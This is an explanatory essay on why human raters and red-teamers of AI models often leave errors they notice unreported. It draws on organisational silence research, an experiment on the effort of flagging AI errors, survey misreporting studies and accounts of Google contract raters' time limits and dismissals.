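# Why human raters and red-teamers fail to report model errors they notice

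## Where an error report can be lost between rater and developer

Raters are paid to judge, compare or correct an AI model's outputs. Red-teamers try to make a model fail so that its developer can fix the failure. Developers use the judgements of both to train models and to decide whether a model is fit for release. Some of the errors these people notice never reach the developer, because the person who noticed was short of time, feared losing the job, or thought nobody would read the comment. Organisational researchers call this withholding employee silence and have written about it for decades, but the concept has only recently been applied to AI work.

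### Who checks the models

According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Contractors are also instructed in a guide to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns or personal information. A rater can therefore report a problem through the rating or by escalating the task. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

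Some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document in Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), and some of those contractors only review the work of others. Many work through an intermediary. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 in the same business, supplying lawyers, coders, bankers and journalists to clients such as OpenAI and Meta for up to $150 an hour.

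Other raters earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers surveyed. AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, published the report, so workers with grievances may be over-represented.

Raters do several kinds of work, which *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides into labelling (saying what is in a picture), evaluation (judging which answer is better) and production (writing a good answer). The freelance journalists in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* did all three between them. Darius Osborne checks AI-generated videos for Meta and labels visual errors. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, where part of the job was tracing how the chatbot Grok had arrived at invented facts and correcting them. Bisma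 Farooq flagged incorrect language for Invisible Technologies, which paid by the task, so extra time on a doubtful item lowered Farooq's hourly earnings.

A common evaluation task is a comparison. The rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will favour. It gives every answer a score *r*, and in the usual formulation the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

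1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. When one answer leads by two points, the predicted chance that the rater will prefer it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, without further input from the original rater. A rater who notices a false date in answer A but picks A anyway has added a training example in which the answer with the false date won. If both answers contain the false date, a label that records only the rater's preference can't record the error.

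Since about 2025 developers have also been hiring experts to write scoring guides, or rubrics. They do this because the automatic checks they use to train models on mathematics and programming, such as running a program's tests, work only where a checkable right answer exists, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out. For a legal memo or medical advice, an expert can instead break quality down into explicit criteria. Researchers first used such rubrics to evaluate models and more recently to train them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys work in which expert-written criteria serve directly as the reward, in models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Mercor has advertised for a *Rubrics Writer / Auditor*, warning that projects may end early "depending on needs and performance".

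*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small worked example with 402 prompts, each with a rubric averaging 7.44 yes-or-no criteria from experts. One language model answered the prompts, a second graded the answers against the criteria, and the grades served as the first model's reward. The mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. With eight answers per prompt and five passes, the grader applied each rubric to about 40 answers. If an expert notices that a rubric lacks a criterion and doesn't report it, the omission therefore affects every answer the grader scores with that rubric, whereas a rater who lets one bad answer through affects only one label.

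Instead of rating answers, red-teamers write prompts or build scenarios to try to draw a false or forbidden answer out of a model, and they write up what works. The developer can turn the write-up into training examples, add it to the tests for the next version, or hold back a release. Some red-teamers are staff or contractors, and others work for outside evaluators, organisations that test models before or after release. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving these organisations more to do, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that create them. Both companies have also sought significant control over what evaluators may publish,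 out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). An evaluator under such terms can report only to the developer.

### The five steps

Five things have to happen for a developer to fix an error that a checker could have caught. The checker sees the error, judges it to be an error, and flags it by marking the output as wrong, either inside the task or through a separate channel. The rating system or a supervisor then records the flag in a form that reaches the developer. Finally, someone at the developer acts on it.

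Non-detection is the failure to see an error. Speed, fatigue and the fluency of the answers all contribute to it. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Reports are lost at the judging step mostly because the rater sees something odd, cannot tell whether it is wrong, and lets it stand. In the same survey, 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A rater who knows no pharmacology, for example, can be unable to judge whether a dose is wrong. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, argue that error must be separated from other sources of bad labels: ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity, and the identity of the person labelling. Problems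 from these sources can look alike in the finished data but need different remedies. Raters can still be sure that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Harvey and colleagues note that anyone can reject the label "strawberry" on a photograph of a tree without knowing the species.

People other than the rater also help decide what counts as an error. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at image-annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. Clients and managers fixed the categories, and people at the firms largely took them for granted. The fieldwork predates chatbots, but raters of chatbots work from guides too. A rater can believe an answer is false when the guide counts it as correct. If the rater thinks the guide is wrong but doesn't say so, a report is missing,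 whereas nothing is missing if the rater has come to accept the guide.

Silence is a failure at the flagging step, in which a person sees an error, believes it is one, and does not flag it. If they didn't see the error, the failure is non-detection, and if they saw it but weren't sure it was an error, the failure is uncertainty. More training might fix either of those without helping a rater who already knows that the answer is wrong.

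A flag can disappear after the rater has raised it. In a routine practice that Harvey and colleagues describe, managers collect several labels for each item, keep the majority's, and treat the result as the truth. If one rater in three spots the false date, the vote removes that rater's label from the final data. The developer may also receive a report and ignore it. The rater reported the error in both cases, so an inquiry that counted them as silence would lead the developer to try to correct the wrong people.

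Some invented figures show how the losses combine. Suppose that 100 errors pass in front of raters.

| Step | Share that passes | Errors left | Reports recorded if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater sees the error | 70% | 70 | 36 |
| The rater judges it an error | 80% | 56 | 32 |
| The rater flags it | 50% | 28 | 50 |
| The system records the flag | 90% | 25 | 28 |

About 25 reports reach the developer. If the developer acts on half of them, 12 or 13 of the original 100 errors lead to a change.

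Raters miss 30 errors and stay silent about 28 that they notice. Perfect detection would raise the number of reports only from about 25 to 36, while ending silence would double it to about 50. The rates at each step multiply, so perfecting one step divides the total by that step's old rate (25.2 ÷ 0.7 = 36 and 25.2 ÷ 0.5 = 50.4). Perfecting the step with the lowest rate therefore adds the most reports, wherever that step falls in the sequence.

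The figure of 36 is probably too high, because it assumes that newly caught errors would get through the remaining steps at the old rates. The errors that raters now miss are likely to be subtle, and raters would also feel less sure about them, so a smaller share would probably get through. A workplace that gets everyone to flag errors will also collect more false alarms, which the table leaves out.

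### Why people who see a problem keep quiet

Most of the vocabulary comes from three papers published in the early 2000s. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to widely withhold information about potential problems. They treated this as a collective phenomenon caused by the organisation, whereas earlier explanations might have blamed individual timidity. Their later summary, NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, describes two beliefs behind this silence, that speaking up brings trouble and that it makes no difference. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The question covers a whole career so far, so the figure shows that the experience is common but not how many concerns go unspoken.

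In *Employee silence*, Pinder and Harlos (2001) studied individual employees who believe that their employer has treated them unjustly. They defined silence as withholding one's honest evaluation from people who seem able to change things. By this definition, employees who complain only to family or to colleagues with no power are still silent. Similarly, a rater who posts a chatbot's absurd answer in a group chat to amuse other raters has not reported the error to anyone who seems able to fix it.

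Pinder and Harlos also distinguished two states of silence. Quiescence is conscious and uncomfortable. The employee knows that something is wrong and that there are alternatives, and has not given up, so a little encouragement may be enough to get them to speak up. Acquiescence is a deeper, less conscious state in which the employee has stopped thinking about alternatives.

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) distinguishes three types of silence by motive, because people may stay silent for unrelated reasons.

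Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, the belief that speaking is useless. For example, a rater of legal answers might report twice that a model invents court cases, get no reply, and find more invented cases in the next batch. The rater may then score the answers on style and move on. In a study of 40 employees at knowledge companies, quoted in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, the belief that raising an issue would make no difference was the third most common reason for not raising it.

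Defensive silence comes from fear and corresponds roughly to quiescence. Suppose a contractor sees that the project's guide rewards a dangerous medical answer. The contractor's access to work depends on the supervisor who wrote the guide, and the contract can end at any time. Raising the problem might look like a failure to follow instructions. Reporting it externally may be worse. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that restrictive non-disclosure agreements hinder workers who want to be heard, and the contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press.

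In prosocial silence, a person keeps quiet to protect someone else. In the review system Cox described, for example, a reviewer might find that a colleague has approved a false answer and that the colleague's written comments look as if a chatbot produced them. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. If the reviewer flags the answer, someone may look at the comments, and the colleague may lose the income. The reviewer might therefore let the answer pass. Although the motive is decent, the effect on the training data is the same as if the reviewer had kept quiet out of fear.

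Later studies support parts of this scheme. *Echoes of Silence* (2013) examined silence from futility and silence from fear in two experiments, with 91 and 152 participants, and a survey of 308 working adults. It found that people's overall sense of fair treatment was a significant predictor of silence. A meta-analysis in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* found that speaking up and keeping quiet are close to independent, with an average correlation of −0.15. This is possible because the same person can speak up about some issues and keep quiet about others. For example, a rater can send in a dozen suggestions about the interface but withhold the one report that would embarrass a supervisor.

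The same meta-analysis found that belief in one's own impact is associated mainly with speaking up, while psychological safety, the sense that candour will not be punished, is associated mainly with less silence. This fits defensive silence better than acquiescent silence, which is supposed to be caused entirely by a perceived lack of impact. If the pattern holds for raters, a developer that only tells them their feedback is valuable may get more suggestions but no more of the reports they are afraid to make.

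None of the three types quite describes a paid rater who skips the flag because it takes four unpaid minutes, rather than out of resignation, fear or a wish to protect someone. Later questionnaires on workplace silence add a selfish motive, which comes closer, though "selfish" is a harsh word for someone earning $15 an hour. The classic papers dealt with salaried employees and their grievances, not with work in which every report takes unpaid time.

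### Why a log does not reveal silence

Rating platforms record which answer the rater chose, the score, the comment, and the time spent. Researchers can't use these records to identify errors that raters noticed but didn't report. A rater who accepts a false answer leaves the same record whether they missed the error, saw it and thought it harmless, could not decide, or knew the answer was wrong and clicked "good" anyway.

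A recorded preference may not even show that the rater tried to judge the answers. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox about sabotaging the training by either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. A rater who deliberately picks the worst answer is supplying false information instead of just staying silent, but the choice looks like an ordinary preference in the data.

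The total number of reports does not show where errors are lost either. In the worked example, raters saw 70% of errors and flagged half of those they judged to be errors, which produced about 25 reports. If they saw only 35% but flagged everything they judged to be wrong, the total would be the same: 100 × 0.35 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 25.2. Raters in the first case need a reason to report what they notice, while those in the second need more time and training to notice errors.

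Van Dyne and colleagues argued that observers are more likely to misread people's motives for staying silent than their motives for speaking, because silence offers fewer cues. A manager who gets no error reports from a team may wrongly conclude that the team is careless or content.

A researcher needs evidence from outside the log to tell these cases apart. One way to get it is to plant a known error, wait for the rater's verdict, and then ask privately what the rater noticed, with no consequences for any answer. If the researcher reveals the error first, raters may falsely claim to have seen it, or deny seeing it to avoid admitting that they let it through. Asking before the reveal is better, but the question itself prompts raters to look again.

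There is some indirect evidence that people who work with AI data leave errors they notice unreported. Earlier research that Harvey and colleagues cite found that practitioners regularly identify label errors in public datasets and generally neither document nor publish them. These practitioners use the data and have no duty to report errors, so the finding does not measure how often raters stay silent.

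Acquiescence makes the boundary between non-detection and silence uncertain. If Pinder and Harlos are right that resigned employees become less conscious of what they withhold, a rater whose flags go unanswered for months may stop looking for errors. If asked in private, that rater would truthfully say they had seen no errors. Researchers would count this as non-detection, although it began as silence.

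## An experiment that made flagging an AI error cost extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors and varied only the work needed to report them, to test whether effort keeps people from reporting errors. Each of the 2,784 paid participants in the United States checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. About half could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to type in the right one.

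### Ten tables and eight conditions

The tables listed greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the emissions from electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions along its value chain. Participants read a statement above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The bottom of each screen showed the rules for a valid figure. For example, it had to cover the whole company and could not be a percentage.

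The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong and why. They based the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work on such tables: a figure from the wrong year, a figure from the wrong scope, a misspelt number (two confused digits, for instance), and a figure that broke one of the rules.

The researchers varied two things besides the typed correction. To test whether an early impression of the AI would last, they made the first three suggestions all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. They also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations of these three features.

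All participants saw the same ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, because the first three were part of the manipulation. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong and three were right. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that they marked as wrong.

Beck and colleagues expected fewer corrections when each one took more work, because people tend to save mental effort. They registered this main prediction in advance. It came from survey research on verification, in which one person checks a code that someone else has assigned to a survey answer.

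### Fewer flags, right and wrong

Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). The drops in flags and in rejections of right figures remained in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent, but the difference in accuracy did not. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to underreport errors as weak.

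The extra work therefore reduced the number of error reports without making the checking less accurate overall. This is little reassurance to a developer who wants to hear about errors, because leaving a correct figure alone raises accuracy as much as catching a wrong one.

The two-point advantage may also depend on a single table. Three of the seven suggestions were right, so accuracy could rise by two points only if overcorrection fell by almost five, or by more if undercorrection also rose. The BlackBerry table left the most room for such a fall. Its suggested figure was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Anything that discouraged the others from flagging it would have improved accuracy on this table. With an easier table in its place, the advantage might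 have disappeared or reversed.

The bonus made no measurable difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that it was too small, that participants did not expect to win it, or that they were already doing their best on a hard task. It was certainly small, since only a tenth of those offered it could win, which made it worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, about 4% of the fee. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a substantial reward for each correct flag would do.

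Early impressions made no difference either. Participants who started with three wrong suggestions later flagged about as often as those who started with three right ones.

Participants' attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of their performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers had measured it a week earlier with six questions in a survey that seemed unrelated. The more sceptical half of participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who liked AI accepted more wrong figures, which fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

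This finding needs more caution than the one about typed corrections. Only 1,230 participants, 44% of the total, had answered the attitude survey. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. In addition, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so a habit of rejecting them could raise accuracy. The same habit could lower accuracy in a batch where one answer in twenty is wrong.

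Participants who had skipped the survey performed much like those with favourable attitudes. Beck and colleagues point out that an ordinary project would recruit people like these, because it doesn't ask raters about their attitudes.

The kind of error mattered far more than having to type a correction. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the figures that broke a rule. Typing a correction takes about as long for each kind of error, so effort cannot explain most of the 51-point gap between misspelt numbers and figures that broke a rule. Participants must often have failed to see that a rule applied, or been unsure whether it did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are accessible and whether a person can detect them. In this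 experiment the rules were on every screen, but participants still missed most of the figures that broke one.

The percentages come from the 2025 preprint. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reported the same number of participants and pattern of results in the abstract of the version that the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in April 2026, but gave no percentages there.

### A higher threshold or poorer eyesight

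The drop in overcorrection may help explain why participants accepted more errors. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signal from noise, distinguishes two possible reasons. People may have low sensitivity, meaning they are poor at telling the two apart, or a high response criterion, meaning they need a lot of evidence before they respond. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses both concepts to model people who make decisions with the help of an automated system.

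In a checking task, the signal is an error. Each suggestion seems more or less suspicious to the rater. Wrong suggestions seem more suspicious on average, but some right ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion raised by wrong suggestions and by right ones, measured in standard deviations. The rater flags a suggestion whenever their suspicion exceeds the threshold.

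*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the formulas. If H is the share of errors that a person flags and FA is the share of right statements that the person flags by mistake, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

criterion = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. In Beck and colleagues' terms, H is one minus undercorrection, and FA is overcorrection. A criterion above zero means the rater is reluctant to flag.

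Some invented rates show how the two explanations differ.

| Rater | Wrong suggestions flagged | Right suggestions flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |
| With a higher threshold | 63% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| With poorer eyesight | 63% | 37% | 0.7 | 0 |

A rater misses more errors with either poorer eyesight or a higher threshold for rejecting suggestions. Poorer eyesight makes right and wrong suggestions look more alike, so the rater also rejects more of the right ones, while a rater with a higher threshold rejects fewer of them. Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, as we would expect if they had a higher threshold.

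Beck and colleagues did not calculate d′, and seven tables are too few to estimate it well for any one person. With so few items, many people flag all of the errors or none, and the formula gives an infinite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. A participant who caught all four errors would get a rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This avoids infinite values, but an estimate based on four errors is still imprecise.

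### What participants may have seen

A higher threshold for flagging does not prove that participants kept quiet about errors they noticed. Someone who lets a figure stand when they think it has a 40% chance of being wrong does not believe it is an error. Nobody asked the participants privately what they had noticed, so the results do not show how many of the accepted errors they had recognised.

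Some participants may also have avoided the extra work by not looking for errors. Suppose a rater clicks "correct" on one table in ten without reading it, and otherwise works as before. The share of wrong suggestions flagged falls from 70% to 63%, and the share of right ones flagged falls from 30% to 27%. Both rates drop, much as they would with a higher threshold for flagging, but in this case the extra work would have kept the rater from noticing the errors in the skipped tables.

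Beck and colleagues doubt that careless clicking was common. Accuracy varied greatly from table to table, and the results would have been more uniform if people had clicked the same answer throughout. Participants also often spent longer on a screen than the researchers had expected. This is evidence against people clicking through the whole task, but it doesn't rule out that they occasionally skipped a table.

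Having to type a correction could even have made participants check more carefully. A participant who doubted a correct figure had to search the table for a better one, and may have realised on finding none that the suggestion was right. This would explain the drop in overcorrection without any reluctance to flag, but not why participants accepted more wrong figures.

The timing records do not show whether participants noticed the errors they accepted. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong suggestions and 55 on screens with right ones. Hesitating over a noticed error might add time, but accepting it saves the time needed to type a correction, so the averages could hide both effects. The study also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors people would have avoided by working alone.

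### How effort raises the threshold

A simple model shows why extra work should affect people who have already noticed something. Let p be the chance, in the rater's own judgement, that an answer is wrong. A flag brings the rater a benefit b if it is right and a penalty f if it is wrong, and it costs effort c in either case. Accepting the answer brings nothing and costs nothing. The expected value of a flag is then

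pb − (1 − p)f − c

The rater gains from flagging only if this is above zero, which means that

p > (c + f) / (b + f)

In this example, a correct flag earns 10 points and a mistaken one loses 5. If the effort of flagging is worth 2 points, the confidence threshold for flagging is 7/15, or 0.47. If the effort rises to 5, the threshold becomes 10/15, or 0.67. A rater who is 60% sure that an answer is wrong would flag it in the first case, for an expected gain of 2, but would expect to lose 1 by flagging it in the second, even with the same evidence and the same ability to spot the error.

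At a threshold of 0.47, the rater flags every answer that seems more likely wrong than right. At 0.67, the rater doesn't flag answers that seem to have between a 50% and 67% chance of being wrong. If believing that an answer is wrong means thinking it more likely wrong than right, the effort of flagging stops the rater from reporting believed errors in this range. This happens once c exceeds (b − f)/2, which is 2.5 here.

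Under the model, raters should first stop reporting the errors they are least sure about. A rater who is certain of an error still gains from flagging it as long as the benefit exceeds the effort. Beck and colleagues' results are compatible with this but do not test it, because their detection rates for each kind of error combine participants who had to type a correction with those who did not.

Many raters may get little or no benefit from a correct flag. At $15 an hour, four unpaid minutes are worth a dollar. If a rater earns nothing from the report and doesn't care whether the error is fixed, the threshold is above 1, and even a rater who is certain of the error has no reason to report it. A time limit, such as those at Google's contractors, discourages reporting further because the minutes come out of a fixed allowance.

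So far, the model has included no penalty for missing an error. If someone else may discover the error and impose a penalty m, the threshold falls to (c + f) / (b + f + m). With an effort of 5 and a penalty of 5 for a missed error, the threshold drops from 0.67 back to 0.50. The more general formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also includes the reward for leaving a true statement alone and the proportion of statements that are true. On this account, people over-rely on AI when their threshold is too lenient towards its output for what is at stake, and are reflexively suspicious when it is too strict. But the rater's stakes can differ from the developer's, so a threshold that is sensible for someone paid by the task can be far too high for the company that will train a model on the answers.

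### Survey respondents who learn to answer no

Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, who wrote *Bias in the Loop* with two other researchers, had earlier studied the same problem in surveys. They wrote a chapter on it with Roger Tourangeau for Engel's *Survey Measurements* (2015). The chapter examines how people misreport to shorten an interview, rather than to hide embarrassing facts. The researchers call this motivated misreporting.

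It often occurs with filter questions, which decide whether a respondent gets follow-up questions. A survey might ask whether someone has ever had a full-time job and, after a yes, ask for the dates, weekly hours and industry. If it then asks about part-time jobs in the same way, the respondent can work out that every yes leads to more questions. Researchers call this the interleafed format. In the grouped format, all the filter questions come before the follow-ups, so respondents cannot learn the pattern in time to use it.

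*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) compared the grouped and interleafed formats in several surveys that had randomly assigned people to one or the other. In one survey, from April 2012, 3,767 members of a Dutch internet panel answered 13 filter questions about the past month's purchases, such as groceries, clothes and cinema tickets. Each yes led to two more questions. Respondents said yes to 42.9% of the filter questions in the grouped format and 36.6% in the interleafed format, or about one-seventh fewer.

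The next month's survey of the same panel gave 43.3% and 35.6%. In a German telephone survey of 1,200 people, the figures were 42.4% and 37.9%. Among 304 Americans interviewed face to face, they were 49.5% and 46.2%, a smaller gap that chance could more easily explain. Bach and colleagues suggest that people may answer more honestly in person.

The researchers had expected the people least willing to take part in a survey to misreport the most, but found little evidence of this. If raters are similar, a developer could not solve the problem just by removing the reluctant ones.

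This research bears on silence more directly than the emissions experiment does. People usually know whether they bought clothes last month, so a false no probably isn't a failure to notice. But the grouped format might have produced false yeses, since some people tend to agree regardless of the question. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, tested this by comparing answers in a telephone survey with administrative records. They found strong support for underreporting in the interleafed format, though it does not always occur, and less support for a tendency to agree.

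*The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011) reported that the gap between the formats grew with the number of filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder. Both conditions are common in rating work, where a shift can contain far more than ten items and a correction may need research. Beck and colleagues suspect that their task was too short to show the full effect of a required correction.

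There is also evidence that survey findings don't simply carry over to paid online work. Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, in *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, gave a 267-item survey to about 400 people, recruited from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and an online panel. The format made no significant difference. Over 29 filter questions, respondents averaged about 11.5 noes in the grouped format and 11.6 in the interleafed one. The sample was much smaller than the Dutch one, but the averages show no sign of an effect as large as the one in the Dutch study.

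Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge whether answers are wrong and another group correct the ones they flag. The first group would then do the same amount of work whichever verdict they gave. This resembles the grouped format and could have a similar drawback. In the 2011 experiment, grouping left more of the follow-up questions unanswered but did not make answers to the filter questions more accurate. A developer who separates the two jobs should also expect more wrong flags along with the right ones, and would have to pay the second group to sort them out.

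## Google's contract raters: timed tasks, a rule against skipping, and dismissals

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, flagging an error took a little typing, and nobody could lose a job over it. The people who rate Google's AI products have more at stake. They work for outside firms such as Appen and GlobalLogic, often under time limits, and since 2023 several who complained in public or organised their colleagues have lost their jobs. None of these dismissals followed a rater's flag on a model's answer, so they are only indirect evidence about why raters stay silent about errors.

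### Two or three minutes for a ten-minute check

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen employee, had rated Google products for ten years and by 2023 was checking answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, for $14.50 an hour. That year he wrote to a US Senate hearing on AI about the raters' working conditions. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023), he said raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. An automated system could lock out anyone who took too long, leaving them without paid work until someone dealt with the problem days or weeks later. Raters could release a task that came with too little time, but releasing too many could also get them locked out.

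It was therefore safest for raters to submit on time, even if they had checked only part of the answer. Stackhouse said that most raters were as accurate as they could be in the time they had, which left "dangerous gaps". Most of these gaps are probably errors the raters didn't detect, since a rater who never reaches the fourth paragraph can't see a false date in it. But the rater knows that paragraph went unchecked, and the submitted rating looks the same as one based on a full check.

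Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a similar account from Bloomberg, which had interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture in 2023 and seen internal documents. Some had as little as three minutes per answer. For certain tasks, Google told them in its guidelines to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater could follow these guidelines and still pass a wrong dose, and more time would help only if Google also asked for a fuller check.

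### Six dismissals and a reinstatement

On 31 May 2023 Stackhouse and five other raters learned by email that they had lost their jobs. Minutes earlier they had received an unsigned non-disclosure agreement, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The reason given in the emails was "business conditions". Michelle Curtis, one of the six, disputed this in Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), saying the company was desperate to hire and was asking colleagues to work extra hours.

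On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to organise. It named Google and Appen as joint employers and accused them of retaliating against organisers, forbidding the six to discuss their dismissal in public, and threatening that wages might fall if workers unionised. On 23 June Appen told the six they would get their jobs back, with back pay.

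The timing supports the union's account, and Curtis's objection weakens the official reason. But the reinstatement, which came nine days after the charges, was not a ruling that Appen or Google had retaliated. The details also come from one side of the dispute.

The six had complained about pay and, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, had also spoken publicly about the danger of faulty AI products developed under such conditions. This is the closest the Appen case comes to a dismissal for reporting model errors. But warning the Senate that Bard's answers go unchecked is very different from marking one of those answers as wrong, which was the raters' job.

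Curtis said afterwards that someone acting alone would not have got the job back. US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. A rater acting alone who reports that a guide rewards false answers may have to rely on whistleblower law instead.

### Skipping a question or adding a note

In December 2024 GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, told its Gemini raters that Google no longer allowed them to skip prompts far outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background receiving a niche cardiology question.

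Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new wording of the rule on skipping tasks, which TechCrunch had found in internal guidance. Under the old guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Under the new ones, they were not to skip prompts requiring specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

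Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson said the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to judge only what they understood. This is a reasonable defence if the rating form has separate scores for layout and accuracy. A rater who knows no cardiology can still notice that an answer is badly organised, and Google would lose that observation if the rater skipped the task.

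The defence is weaker if raters have to enter one overall score on the form. Suppose an answer about a heart drug is clear and well laid out but gives a dangerous dose. Two raters without medical training would give it 4 out of 5 for the parts they understand, while a pharmacist would give it 1.

| What happens | Scores used | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The two untrained raters skip, and the pharmacist rates | 1 | 1 |
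| All three rate, and the system ignores the notes | 4, 4, 1 | 3 |
| All three rate, and the system drops scores that carry a note | 1 | 1 |
| Only the two untrained raters get the task, and the system ignores the notes | 4, 4 | 4 |

A note can therefore preserve the information a skip would give, but only if the developer uses the note when calculating the score. The developer also has to send the task to someone else, which a skip may do automatically. If nobody qualified is available, a skipped task has no score and anyone looking at the data can see the gap, whereas a task with two scores of 4 looks finished.

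A rater who suspects that the dose is too high could also say so in a note, whereas skipping the task would leave no record of the suspicion. But Google asked raters to note their lack of expertise, not possible errors in the answer. Describing a suspicion would also take longer, which could hurt the rater if the time limit is tight.

Most errors that get through under the new rule do so because the rater doesn't know whether the dose is wrong, not because the rater noticed and said nothing. Raters who were unsure used to be able to decline to judge an answer, and the rule removed that option.

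### What averaging can and cannot repair

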